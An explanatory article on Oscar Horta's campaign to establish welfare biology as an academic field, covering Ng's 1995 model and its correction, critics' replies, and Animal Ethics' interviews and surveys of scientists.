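# Oscar Horta's advocacy for welfare biology as an academic field

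## Yew-Kwang Ng's proposal for a science of animal welfare in nature

Welfare biology is the proposed scientific study of how well or badly animals fare, especially animals living in the wild. Oscar Horta, a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain, is one of its main promoters. He writes about speciesism, the unjustified discrimination against those who do not belong to a certain species, and in 2012 he co-founded the nonprofit Animal Ethics. According to its *Vision, Mission and Values* (2017), all sentient beings, those that can have good or bad experiences, deserve equal moral consideration. Horta and the organisation want universities to study the welfare of wild animals, including harms that humans do not cause, such as hunger, parasites and cold, so that people can learn how to help. In *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering*,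 Horta (2018) told a London audience that much of the existing writing came from philosophers and that the field needed biologists.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, then at Monash University in Australia, named and defined welfare biology and made many of its opening arguments in a 1995 paper in *Biology and Philosophy*. In an interview with Carpendale (2013), *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, he recalled that he had been reading biology in the evenings for pleasure when he noticed that biologists studied how animals behave, evolve and multiply but scarcely ever their welfare. Biology had no counterpart to welfare economics. Ng spent at least three times as long on the resulting paper as on any he had published before.

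### What the existing sciences study

Animal welfare science is the established field that tries to measure how animals feel. It began some decades ago out of public concern about how people treated animals in their control, and it still mostly studies animals that people keep or directly affect. According to Animal Ethics' *Welfare biology*, researchers in the field who study wild species mostly look at zoos and rehabilitation centres, at towns and farmland, or at the effects of hunting and trade. That leaves out the great majority of wild animals. Animal Ethics does cite an exception, a 1994 article by Kirkwood, Sainsbury and Bennett on how to assess the welfare of free-living wild animals, published a year before Ng's paper.

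Ecology studies how organisms relate to one another and to their surroundings, including their population sizes, life histories, behaviour and feeding relationships. An ecologist may know what share of a brood starves without asking what starving is like for the animal. Conservation biologists aim to protect species, populations and ecosystems, so they value individuals chiefly as members of these.

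Both fields keep records of survival and breeding, but these are not a reliable measure of welfare. Beausoleil, Mellor and colleagues (2018) explain in *"Feelings and Fitness" Not "Feelings or Fitness"* that an animal can survive for a long time in a chronically unpleasant state, and that one that fails to breed has not necessarily suffered. Ng similarly complained that when biologists did use the word "welfare", they meant fitness for survival or the abundance of a species.

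### Welfare as an area, and three questions about it

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), Ng defines welfare narrowly, as the integral of an animal's feelings over time. On a graph with pleasant feelings above a neutral line, unpleasant ones below it, and distance from the line showing intensity, the animal's welfare over any period is the area above the line minus the area below it. For example, an hour of mild pleasure at +1 and ten minutes of pain at −6 cancel out.

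Putting every feeling on one scale is a large assumption. Ng defends it by arguing that differences in kind matter only through things like intensity, duration and side effects. Enjoying a view and enjoying a cup of tea are different feelings, but if they were equal in those respects, he would not mind which one he had. Anyone who thinks that health or natural behaviour is good for an animal in itself, whatever the animal feels, will want a wider definition of welfare.

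Ng derives three basic questions from this definition: which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how to increase it. He models them on the three questions that economics students learn: what to produce, how, and for whom.

Ng expected two objections from scientists, one of which was that nobody can measure welfare. He conceded that measurement is hard, but pointed to partial methods based on animals' choices, hormones and other bodily correlates of feeling, and repetitive abnormal behaviour. Archaeology, cosmology and meteorology also study quantities that are hard to measure precisely, but are still sciences.

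The other objection was that welfare is a moral notion, so a science of welfare would really be ethics. Ng thought this the more damaging objection if true. He answered it with Hume's law, the principle that no statement about what ought to happen follows from statements of fact alone. Whether a dog is suffering is a question of fact. The suffering is subjective, since only the dog feels it, but it is as real as a toothache that only one person feels. If research showed that some measure would raise the welfare of dogs, it would not follow that anyone should take the measure. That conclusion also needs a moral premise, such as that raising the welfare of some is desirable when nobody else loses by it. Ng compares an engineer who finds that a bridge would be sound and would cost less than a given sum. If the authorities have already decided to build on those terms, the finding settles whether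 to build, but the engineering does not become a moral doctrine. Ng allows that values may well influence what biologists choose to study, but a biologist who does not want to advocate anything can still do the research.

Ng answers the first question, which species have welfare, by appealing to plasticity, the capacity to choose between responses to a situation rather than follow a fixed one. Consciousness uses energy (the human brain is about 2–3% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy), so natural selection will preserve it only if it helps an animal survive and breed. It can help only by changing what the animal does. In a species whose every response is fixed, consciousness would therefore use energy without any benefit, and Ng infers that such species are not conscious.

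The converse, that every plastic species is conscious, does not follow, so Ng adds it as an axiom. He also assumes that consciousness guides choice only through reward and punishment, an axiom he admits is much more debatable. He needs it to conclude that these species are "affective sentients", his term for beings that can feel good or bad, because a conscious being might see colours or sense a touch without liking or disliking either, and its welfare would then always be zero.

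It is hard to decide which animals are plastic, because conscious creatures can also have mechanical habits. A goose that starts to roll a stray egg back to her nest will complete the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Ng had caught himself doing something similar when he reached to push in his car's choke moments after seeing that it was already in. He thought biologists could fairly readily accept that birds and mammals are plastic, and left the question open for fish, frogs and invertebrates.

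### The argument from numbers of offspring

Ng begins his answer to the second question with arithmetic. If a population is roughly stable, each adult female leaves on average no more than one daughter that survives to breed. Yet a starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 in a brood, and an eastern oyster half a million to a million at one spawning. Nearly all the rest starve or are killed by predators, most of them well before they are old enough to mate. Ng thinks an animal that eats well and breeds probably has positive welfare, but he finds it difficult to imagine that the typical animal, which does neither for long, has positive welfare overall. Horta later made the same arithmetic central to his own appeals.

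Ng's figures make his argument look stronger than it is, because they are counts of eggs, and an egg that a fish swallows before anything in it can feel has no welfare, good or bad. How many of the million oysters belong in the sum depends on the answer to his first question, which he did not have. He also includes males that never win a mate among the sufferers, but the point Beausoleil and colleagues make about failure to breed counts against this.

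The third question is how to raise welfare, and Ng approaches it with an invented example. Each adult in a population has ten offspring. Three survive to breed, with a lifetime welfare of +2 each, and seven die young at −1 each. The total for the ten is

3 × 2 + 7 × (−1) = −1.

Now let each adult have five offspring, of which two survive:

2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = +1.

The change comes entirely from fewer early deaths per survivor, since no individual life has improved. Ng then lets both populations grow from ten adults. The first triples every generation, so its total welfare falls from −10 to about −35 billion after twenty generations. The second only doubles, and its total welfare rises from +10 to about 10.5 million. Natural selection can favour the faster growth, even though it increases misery.

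These results depend on the values +2 and −1, which Ng chose for illustration. If he had set an early death at −0.5, the ten-offspring population would have scored +2.5. The example does show that the birth rate that is best for reproduction can differ from the one that is best for welfare. Ng adds a result from the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of competing species, in which the size of each population at equilibrium does not depend on how fast it can grow. In that model, lower birth rates would prevent many early deaths without reducing the number of animals alive.

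### The Buddhist Premise and its correction

Ng also wanted an evolutionary reason to think that suffering predominates. He called the resulting claim, that evolution produces more total suffering than total enjoyment, the Buddhist Premise.

In Ng's account, animals are motivated by the difference between how success and failure feel. A large pleasure for eating and a smaller pleasure for starving would therefore be enough to make them eat and avoid starving. Ng explains why they also suffer by arguing that both enjoyment and suffering take energy and tissue to produce. If each extra unit of either takes more than the last, the most efficient way to create a wide difference is to make success pleasant and failure unpleasant.

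To see what happens when failure is common, let E be the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds and S the suffering of one that fails. C_E and C_S are the biological costs of producing them, and n is the number of failing animals for each successful one. Evolution, in the model, makes the gap E + S as large as it can within a fixed budget, C_E + nC_S. One more unit spent on the suffering of every failing animal takes n units away from the enjoyment of the successful one. At the best division of the budget such a shift gains nothing, which gives the condition

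nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S),

where the prime marks the extra feeling that one more unit of cost buys. Ng assumed that the two functions have the same shape and that both are concave, meaning that they flatten as cost rises. It follows that when n is above 1, C_S is smaller than C_E, and each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species, and had not expected it. But there are n failures to every success, and he judged from a drawn curve that their suffering still adds up to more than the enjoyment: nS is greater than E.

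The last step does not follow. Zach Groff, a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, noticed the mistake and revised the argument with Ng, according to *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019) by Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that researches wild animals' welfare. Their correction, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019), appeared in the same journal as the original and shows that the outcome depends on how sharply the curves flatten.

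Functions of the form C^a, with a between 0 and 1, make this easy to check. All of them are concave, so all of them meet Ng's original assumptions. Put E = C_E^a and S = C_S^a into the condition above, and it reduces to

E / S = n^(a/(1−a)).

Dividing by n gives the ratio of total enjoyment to total suffering. With a hundred failures for every success, it comes out like this:

| a | Enjoyment of one success ÷ suffering of one failure | Total enjoyment ÷ total suffering |
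|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 1/10 |

With the same hundred failures, the same model can produce 10,000 times as much enjoyment as suffering, or ten times as much suffering as enjoyment. More failures mean more sufferers, but they also increase the resources needed to produce suffering, so each animal suffers less. Ng recognized both effects but misjudged which one must outweigh the other.

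The corrected condition comes from asking when nS exceeds E. Under the first condition, n equals S′/E′, so the inequality becomes S·S′ > E·E′. Each side is half the slope of the squared function, the left at C_S and the right at the larger cost C_E. The inequality therefore holds if the square of the function is concave, meaning that its slope falls as cost rises. Concavity of the function itself is not enough. The square of C^a is C^(2a), whose slope falls as cost rises only when a is below 1/2. The condition is sufficient, as Groff and Ng note, but not necessary, since a square may be concave over only part of its range.

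Nobody knows the shape of the real curves. Groff and Ng try a logarithmic one, because perception often follows a logarithmic law, but the result is still ambiguous. With two failures per success and the scale of the curve set at 1, the balance tips towards suffering once the budget per animal exceeds five thirds of a unit, and nobody knows what a unit corresponds to in a real animal, such as a frog. If a bigger budget means more intense experience, the balance may tip towards suffering in animals that feel more intensely.

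The correction invalidates the proof, but the definition of welfare, the three questions and the case for treating them as questions of fact do not depend on it. The numbers of offspring don't either, though anyone who reasons from them now has to consider how much each early death hurts as well as how many there are. Nor is the correction evidence that happiness predominates in nature. In summarizing the paper, Groff warned readers that suffering might well predominate.

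Some readers took the correction further than that, and Gloor (2026) replies to them in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*. He finds it plausible that a mayfly, which lives only a day or two as an adult, gains little from feeling its injuries. Most sea turtle hatchlings also die young, but those that live may need their limbs for fifty years or more. Selection works through these survivors, so high mortality alone is no reason to expect hatchlings to feel less pain. Hunger also has to keep hurting however common it is, or the animal would stop looking for food. Gloor advises putting little weight on cost models in either direction and studying the lives of actual animals. Groff, whom he quotes, also gives such arguments relatively little weight. That seems right, because a model whose result can change by a factor of 100,000 depending on one unmeasured exponent cannot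 settle Ng's second question. The evidence from outside the model is disputed too, and *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) accuses many writers on the subject of exaggerating how far suffering prevails.

In 1995 Ng called for more research rather than immediate intervention. He wrote that lowering birth rates in the wild would have repercussions throughout the biosphere and was out of the question in the near future. Eighteen years later he told Carpendale that he put the probability of the Buddhist Premise above one half, that even 5% would be reason enough to study the matter, and that wildlife "should be largely left alone" for now. He would start with farm animals, whose suffering people understand better and can reduce more cheaply. He also said the 1995 paper had more potential to reduce suffering than all his work in economics put together. He had sent it to a number of people in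 biology departments after it came out, but none of them replied.

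## Horta's case for a new field

Horta began his London talk by asking the audience to think of a wild animal. Later, he asked what they had chosen. Many had thought of a mammal, a couple of a bird, one each of a reptile, an amphibian and a fish, and some of an invertebrate. When he asked who had thought of a baby animal, only one person had. Horta pointed out that the rest had pictured adults, although most animals die long before adulthood.

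Horta's argument for welfare biology begins with the moral claim that an animal's interests count whatever its species. He defines speciesism to include unfavourable consideration as well as unfavourable treatment, so a person can discriminate against an animal without mistreating it. For example, someone who would rescue a freezing child but gives no thought to a fawn freezing to death may be discriminating against the fawn. Horta told an audience that many people who support animal rights have never considered that wild animals might need help, because the causes of their suffering are natural.

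For the second step, Horta uses Ng's arithmetic of offspring and describes how the young die. Many starve because they never find food. Others freeze, or predators eat them alive. This happens to the overwhelming majority, so Horta regards very bad lives as normal in nature.

The third step in Horta's argument is that people can already help some of these animals. Rescuers save fawns stranded on frozen lakes, and care centres raise orphaned rhinos. Conservationists set up feeders that dispense measured amounts of food when a harsh winter threatens a population, and governments vaccinate wild animals against rabies, mainly to protect people and their animals. People seldom do these things for the welfare of the wild animals themselves, but the animals benefit anyway, and Horta thinks that people could use the same knowledge for the animals' own sake.

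Helping many more wild animals safely would require knowledge that, according to Horta, researchers in existing sciences do not seek. He also argues that anyone who wants to know what ecosystems are like should want to know how the animals in them fare, regardless of whether that knowledge is used to help them. Animal Ethics argues that this research should happen in universities because advocates who do their own studies cannot match the depth of academic work, and their findings carry less weight with policymakers and are less likely to prompt other scientists to follow up.

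### The gap between three fields

Horta named three fields that come close to welfare biology. One is animal welfare science, where even work on free-living animals tends to start from something people have done. Beausoleil (2020), in *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist*, calls her part of the field "Conservation Welfare" because so many of the harms come from conservation programmes that move, confine, exclude or kill large numbers of animals. *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) acknowledges that the welfare of many wild animals may naturally be far from good, but excludes natural harms as a different topic.

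Compassionate conservation, the second field, seeks ways to conserve species without harming individual animals. It limits the methods conservationists may use, but their goal is still to conserve species. A compassionate conservationist might refuse to poison rats that eat seabirds' eggs on an island, but would have no plan to treat the rats for parasites.

The third is ecology. Horta said that neither ecologists nor animal welfare scientists had done any work on how animals fare in the wild. That claim was too strong, given the 1994 article by Kirkwood and colleagues, but he was right that no field focused on natural harms to individual animals.

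### Two routes, and a start in the cities

*Welfare biology* (2020), a chapter Horta wrote with the philosopher Catia Faria for *The Routledge Handbook of Animal Ethics*, describes how the field might come about. They blame the neglect partly on speciesism and partly on an environmental outlook that puts species and ecosystems first, and they propose two ways to end that neglect.

Animal welfare scientists could extend their work to animals outside human care. They have measures of how an animal feels, but developed most of them for animals that a researcher can catch, handle and watch every day. Alternatively, ecologists could add individual welfare to their studies. An ecologist who already records how many nestlings die at each age would also have to find out how long they take to die and what condition they are in during that time. Ecologists have data on whole populations but no measures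 of feeling, so either group would need the other's help.

Faria and Horta also want the field to find "safe, feasible, expectably net-positive interventions", meaning actions expected to do more good than harm. Ng, by contrast, had argued that a biologist could study welfare without wanting to do anything about it. A scientist who doesn't want to intervene in nature could therefore accept Ng's version of the field more easily than theirs.

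Faria and Horta's most concrete suggestion is urban welfare ecology, which Animal Ethics describes as a subfield of welfare biology for wild animals in urban, suburban and industrial areas. Researchers have studied how these animals affect people, what role they play in the local ecology and whether their species need protection, but seldom how individuals fare. Faria and Horta consider these places suitable for small trials because people have already altered them so much. A trial in a housing estate also puts no wilderness at risk. Much of the information would have to come from studies with other purposes. For example, Animal Ethics' *New report about the welfare of urban wild animals* notes high survival among many wild mammals and birds, but urban welfare ecologists would still have to find out how the surviving animals feel.

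Horta's own interest goes well beyond cities. When someone in London asked him whether a vaccinated animal would just die of something else, he replied that some ways of dying involve far more suffering than others. He then turned to whole ecosystems, using elephants as an example. Elephants eat enormous amounts of plant matter. If they disappear, tiny invertebrates eat it instead and have huge numbers of offspring. Slightly larger invertebrates eat those, and so on up a long food chain that involves much suffering. Protecting elephants might therefore spare a great many other animals from suffering without anyone treating them directly.

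Horta gave no figures for this, and it depends on tiny invertebrates being able to feel and on their lives being bad on balance, neither of which anyone has established. If their lives were mildly pleasant, the same reasoning would count against protecting elephants. The example is more useful as a research question than as a reason to protect elephants.

It also fits poorly with where Horta expects the research to begin. Asked whether welfare biologists would study almost only mammals and birds, he said they would surely concentrate on vertebrates at first. He called this a "foot in the door" that would let researchers move on to other animals once the field had won respect. Animal Ethics cites rough estimates of up to 10¹⁴ wild vertebrates and 10¹⁸ arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. By those figures, the field would start with about one animal in ten thousand. If it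 started with mammals and birds, it would also start with the animals to which the argument from huge broods applies least. As evidence that attention will spread, Horta cites animal advocates, who also work mainly on vertebrates but have begun to consider invertebrates.

### Are wild lives as bad as Horta thinks?

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, the philosophers Heather Browning, a former zookeeper, and Walter Veit challenge the second step of the argument. They want to debunk, at least partly, the "hellish" view of nature that they think has replaced the idyllic one Horta set out to debunk.

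They begin with deaths, arguing that predators usually kill quickly because live prey may escape. Shock may also dull the pain. Rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect, which suggests that the rats' own opioids cause it. Even a bad death is usually short compared with the life before it, though this argument is weakest for animals that live only a few days.

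Browning and Veit accuse writers on the subject of listing the miseries of animals' lives and leaving out the pleasures. Hunger feels bad, but eating feels good, and so does curling up in a den after being cold. Young animals play, and birds seem to enjoy singing. Prey animals change where they feed when predators are nearby, but this may be caution rather than constant fear, since chronic stress damages the body and natural selection should work against it. Browning and Veit also suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, though they have no measurement of this.

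They then rework an example of Horta's. An Atlantic cod can produce two million eggs, of which about two become adults in a stable population. Horta supposed that a tenth of the eggs hatch, that there is a one in ten chance that the young can feel, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies:

2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

Browning and Veit rate that suffering at 100 out of 100 and assume that the two survivors each live for sixteen years with an average enjoyment of only 0.1. The suffering comes to about 230 (2.3 days × 100) and the enjoyment to 1,168 (2 × 5,840 days × 0.1). The enjoyment is therefore about five times the suffering (they say more than eight, but their figures do not give that). So even if most individuals have bad lives, total suffering need not exceed total enjoyment.

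This is a good point about the logic, but the result is as fragile as Ng's invented numbers. If each death takes a minute instead of ten seconds, which is still faster than starvation usually is, the suffering rises to almost 1,400 and outweighs the enjoyment.

Much also depends on what very young animals can feel. Browning and Veit suggest that their experience may be dim, since a complex brain takes a lot of resources to develop and does little to help an animal whose survival depends mostly on luck. Asher Soryl, Andrew Moore and colleagues argue the opposite in *The Case for Welfare Biology* (2021). Young without parental care have to find food and avoid danger from the start, so they may need feelings to guide them more than protected young do.

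The case for research mostly does not depend on Horta's pessimism, because people can have reason to study what makes wild animals suffer without believing that most of these animals have miserable lives. Browning and Veit agree with Horta that there is a great deal of suffering in nature and that people should not ignore it. They want scientists to measure welfare in the wild, and they support cautious intervention.

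But the pessimism affects what people would do with the results. If most wild lives contain more suffering than enjoyment, having fewer wild animals looks like an improvement, and clearing a forest could count as a kindness. If most are good, clearing it destroys something valuable. Browning and Veit add that even if most are bad, reducing the suffering is better than removing the animals, since it creates good lives instead of merely preventing bad ones. Because so much depends on the unknown balance of suffering and enjoyment, their doubts are a reason to do the research sooner. They are also a reason not to present welfare biology as the study of wild animal suffering, as Horta did in the title of his talk, because that name assumes one answer.

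### Does it need to be a separate discipline?

Soryl and colleagues want a new discipline because they think neither animal welfare science nor conservation biology is adequate. Animal welfare scientists usually cooperate with industries that use animals. They are good at assessing particular animals in settings people have arranged, but an ecosystem contains far more animals and variables. Conservation biologists know how to study wild populations, but tend to put populations and ecosystems ahead of individual animals. Soryl and colleagues also point out that wildlife rehabilitators and pest controllers have no baseline for welfare and assume that life in the wild is acceptable, which nobody has checked. They would model the new discipline on conservation biology, a "crisis discipline" whose practitioners borrowed methods from several sciences to deal with an urgent problem and were always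 open about their values.

Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, reply that Ng was right to call for a science of wild animal welfare but that it doesn't need a new discipline. They think scientists ignored his 1995 paper partly because it contained no empirical data and did not seriously engage with animal welfare science. Ng returned to the subject in 2016, and none of the seventeen commentators who responded was a welfare scientist. Veit and Browning similarly criticize Soryl and colleagues for calling for a discipline without giving it a specific method. They see no intrinsic difference between wild and captive animals, so they think researchers should adapt existing measures. They accept that some new methods will be necessary, along with more evolutionary biology and ecology.

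The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Veit and Browning recommend one of the two routes that Faria and Horta had already proposed, and everyone involved wants to combine welfare measures with ecology. Soryl and colleagues' complaint about cooperation with farming is weak, because a method for detecting pain works the same way regardless of its inventor's views on farming. Their point about scale is better, because assessing one horse accurately does not show what happens to the welfare of the whole herd, or of the animals competing with it for grass, when the herd doubles in size.

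Modeling the welfare of a population requires first being able to measure welfare in individuals, and most of the people who know how to do that are animal welfare scientists. Veit and Browning's advice is therefore better for the near future. The risk is that natural harms will remain marginal in animal welfare science, which has mostly neglected them for decades.

A related disagreement is about timing. Veit and Browning sympathize with Ng's later view that farmed animals should come first. Faria (2016) disagreed in *Why we should not postpone awareness of wild animal suffering*, arguing that current efforts for animals should include raising awareness of those in the wild. This disagreement is more about the order of campaigns than the merits of research, which takes years to produce anything a campaign could use.

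### Can anyone intervene safely?

In *Wild animal suffering is intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it. But they argue that ecosystems are so complex that nobody has reason to predict that an intervention would reduce suffering rather than make it worse.

Soryl and colleagues, who favour intervention in principle, describe how this could happen. If people guard leatherback turtle hatchlings from predators, more turtles grow up, but the predators may go hungry and the extra turtles compete with other animals for resources. Feeding starving deer helps one generation, but the deer then have more young that also need food, and people can't keep increasing the supply forever.

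Horta replied with Dayron Terán, a colleague at Santiago de Compostela, in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively* (2023). Instead of the large schemes, they defend measures that people already take or could soon adopt: rescuing animals from harmful weather, vaccinating them, and helping those that live alongside humans in towns. Animal Ethics' *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023) explains that they chose these measures partly because surveyed scientists thought them likely to win support, and because the measures could lead to further work. Horta and Terán also discuss uncontroversial measures that might reduce total suffering across an ecosystem.

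This is a sufficient answer to someone who thinks nothing can be done, since a vaccinated fox does not die of rabies. It is a weaker answer to Delon and Purves, who worry about all the other animals, including the voles that the surviving fox will go on to eat. Horta can hardly dismiss such side effects as too small to matter, because his elephant example depends on side effects being larger than the direct effect. Nobody has counted the side effects of most existing programmes.

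Delon and Purves conclude, however, that justifying an intervention would require models of its effects on biodiversity, ecosystem function and animals' well-being. Welfare biologists would build the models of well-being. Delon and Purves's argument is therefore a reason to do the research Horta wants before intervening on a large scale. It would also be an argument against the research only if such models were impossible in principle, and Browning and Veit find that degree of pessimism unwarranted.

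### The conflict with conservation

Conservationists have a different worry, which better predictions would not remove. They want to preserve species and the natural processes that connect them. Those processes include predation, hunger and competition, which are also among the main causes of the suffering that Horta wants to reduce. An ecosystem without predation or competition would be something like a very large zoo. Some philosophers have proposed genetically altering predators so that they no longer hunt, or prolific species so that they have fewer young.

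Environmental ethicists add that welfare is only one of the things worth protecting. A forest may matter for its history, its diversity or its wildness, and people who redesign it for the animals' benefit are claiming to know what is best for creatures they barely understand. Critics also object that if wild lives are mostly bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare overrides every other value, it would follow that the huge loss of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years was a good thing.

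Horta does not have to accept all three of those assumptions. He thinks people can improve the lives of wild animals, and Browning and Veit have given reasons to doubt that most of those lives are bad. In *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics* (2018), he looked for points on which the two sides might agree and argued for more research. The two sides have some common ground in practice. Feeding stations and vaccines can help both a threatened population and the individual animals in it, and a manager who has already decided to reduce a deer herd could use evidence about which method causes the least suffering.

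The disagreement about values remains, though. When someone in London asked whether the extinction of an animal species should matter as human extinction does, Horta answered that people who care about animals are not really concerned with the species as such. He also said that welfare biologists should study which direction ecosystems ought to take to reduce suffering. Under Ng's distinction between facts and values, a conservationist could reject both statements and still use the field's findings. But Horta needs ecologists to produce those findings, and he is asking them to help build a field whose leading advocates do not value species for their own sake.

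## How Animal Ethics tried to start the field

Animal Ethics chose to persuade universities to research welfare biology rather than hire researchers and publish all their findings itself. In 2019 and 2020, it published three studies on how to do this.

Animal Ethics explains the choice in *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020), ranking five reasons from least to most important. The least important is that a university can support someone through decades of difficult research, while a charity depends on donors who may lose interest. The second and third are that academic work has more depth and that policymakers trust it more. The fourth is that a subject with its own courses can change the values of the students who take them. Animal Ethics worried most about the fifth, losing credibility. If well-known scientists ignore or reject work from outside academia, people may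 come to see the whole subject as pseudoscience, and advocates could need decades to repair the damage. The three studies ran this risk themselves, since they were published by a charity and not a journal.

### How three other fields began

To learn how scientific fields start, Animal Ethics looked at ten that had formed in recent decades and picked three for closer study: animal welfare science, conservation biology and cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour. Of the sixteen experts it approached, eight agreed to take part, four declined and four did not reply. The team held seven interviews of about 45 minutes each and read the fields' founding texts and histories.

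Animal welfare science grew out of public concern. In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison described factory farms in her book *Animal Machines*, and the outcry led the government to set up a committee of experts under Professor Rogers Brambell. After the committee reported in 1965, the government brought in new regulations and paid for research on how animals feel. Later laws required welfare assessments, which created jobs for people who could do them. Few scientists had shown any interest beforehand, and Animal Ethics doubts that the field would have formed when it did without this outside pressure. But because the research relied on public money, researchers tended to study what governments found useful, which was often not what animal advocates wanted to know.

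Conservation biology had scientists committed to it from the start, but they also needed outside money. In the 1970s Bruce Wilcox, then a doctoral student, noticed that conservationists were not using the theory ecologists had developed. He and his colleagues asked the US National Science Foundation for a small grant to hold a conference, but it refused. Thomas Lovejoy of the World Wildlife Fund found the money, and the conference took place in San Diego in 1978. A second one in 1985 led to a professional society and a journal. Laws such as the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 had required government agencies to use scientific evidence, so students could expect to find work. Universities and colleges had 16 programmes in conservation biology in 1990 and 108 in 2006.

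Cognitive ethologists had no public campaign supporting them and very little outside funding. The zoologist Donald Griffin launched the field with a book in 1976. He avoided moral questions because the idea that animals have minds was already controversial enough. Other scientists have since adopted much of his outlook, but the field has stayed small.

Animal advocates never saw a reason to fund the field, but it is unclear whether Griffin's caution was the cause. Animal Ethics points out that the field may have been cautious because it had so little support. All three fields studied survived, and without failed fields for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether conferences and journals make a field succeed or whether most groups of enthusiasts organise them anyway. Wilcox was also the only conservation biologist interviewed. Animal Ethics admits that general rules were hard to draw,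 and that it would have recommended many of the helpful actions without doing the study.

Its more useful advice is that journals and conferences are unrealistic when a field has hardly any scientists, because a journal needs enough authors to fill it and a conference needs people to attend. At that stage, researchers can publish in respected journals and define their terms clearly. Supporters can pay for small projects and seminars, and introduce interested scientists to one another. Wilcox added that most scientists do not care much about the philosophy behind a field and want protocols and a problem to work on.

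He also advised founders to be "somewhat covert in your thinking" about their values. Animal Ethics was not convinced, because governments and charities had funded animal welfare science and conservation biology for their moral aims. But welfare biology is a harder case, because many biologists do not share, or even recognise, the aim of reducing natural suffering.

### Fifteen interviews

*Scientists' attitudes toward improving the welfare of animals in the wild* (Horta, 2019) reported how biologists and vets reacted to that aim. Animal Ethics invited 386 scientists and interviewed 15 of them, or 3.9%. Eight were biologists, five were veterinary scientists and two worked in environmental studies.

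The interviewers asked what "wild animal suffering" meant. Most of the veterinary scientists talked about animals that were ill, hungry or in pain, but only two of the eight biologists did. Others thought of damage people cause or of declining populations, and one compared the idea to worrying about the harms that bacteria suffer.

The interviewers then described five ways of helping. Some scientists would rescue animals from a forest fire whatever its cause. Others would do so only if people were to blame, but many of them added that people cause most fires, so in practice they would nearly always support a rescue. Feeding starving foxes and rabbits in a drought raised the worry that the animals would multiply and come to depend on people. One scientist described how people had fed animals, whose numbers then grew, and later exterminated them as pests.

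When a population was too large, most interviewees preferred birth control to shooting, although two thought populations should regulate themselves. Several would vaccinate deer against a painful disease. Two objected if the disease was natural, and one of them said a vaccine would save an animal "who should die". Another supported the vaccine, but when the interviewer excluded conservation as a reason, he asked what other reason there could be.

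Ridding birds of a painful parasite got slightly less support. One scientist warned about ivermectin, a drug farmers use against parasites in livestock. It passes into the animals' dung and kills the beetles that break the dung down. Only fifteen people took part, so small differences in support mean little, and Horta found no clear ranking.

None of the interviewees opposed research on the welfare of wild animals, not even those who thought people should leave natural suffering alone. This fits Ng's argument that a scientist can study welfare without wanting to change it. But some interviewees took "welfare" to mean the state of a population or its habitat, even after the interviewer explained the question, so they may have approved of research that conservation biologists already do.

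Money was the barrier they named most often. A veterinary scientist who had applied for grants for many years had almost never received one for work on wild animals, unless it also concerned people or the animals people use. He added that papers on animal welfare get few citations, so they do little for a career. A biologist said that she was trained to think about populations, and that colleagues might consider a researcher who cared about individuals too emotional to be objective. Another biologist got around this attitude by telling colleagues that poor welfare changes how animals behave, which makes data about them less reliable.

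Horta judged that the habit of ignoring individual animals was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. Some interviewees thought established scientists were unlikely to change, so he recommended funding young researchers in particular and training ecologists in animal welfare science. The focus on young researchers fits awkwardly with the experience of Emily Patterson-Kane, an animal welfare scientist, who said in an interview for the history of the three fields that she had seen everyone ignore groups without important members, whether or not those groups were right.

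### The survey of scholars and students

Animal Ethics tested these ideas on more people in *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020). The survey described three imaginary research projects, all meant to benefit the animals themselves. In one, scientists would develop a vaccine against a painful disease in a species that was not threatened. In another, they would look for ways to reduce harms to animals in towns, including through urban planning. In the third, they would study how to help animals survive extreme weather.

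Animal Ethics emailed 3,905 scholars and received 111 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 2.8%. Volunteers also passed questionnaires to students at their universities, and 226 students filled them in. The student response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many students saw the questionnaire. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement.

| Project | It would produce useful knowledge (scholars) | It would produce useful knowledge (students) | Fellow scholars would support it (scholars) | University departments would support it (scholars) |
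|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 89% | 89% | 80% | 56% |
| Animals in towns | 92% | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Extreme weather | 85% | 81% | 74% | 73% |

Elsewhere in its report, Animal Ethics puts departmental support for the weather project at 83%, but the project ranks first for departmental support on either figure. Animal Ethics suspects that universities have more money for anything connected with climate change. The urban project, which requires no intervention in the wild, was the favourite on the other questions.

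These percentages cover only the scholars who chose to answer. People who care about wild animals are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about helping them, so the 111 respondents were probably more favorable to the idea than the thousands who did not reply. About 102 respondents agreed that the urban project would be useful, which is 2.6% of everyone Animal Ethics had emailed. Those who did not reply were not necessarily opposed, but support among life scientists in general could be far below 92%, and the survey cannot show how far. The replies were also spread unevenly across countries, with 27 from Colombia and only 10 from the United States.

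Animal Ethics had expected this bias, so it asked scholars about their colleagues and departments as well as themselves. Support was lower in those answers but still above half in every case. This only partly corrects the bias, because people tend to mix with colleagues who think as they do and to overestimate how many others agree with them.

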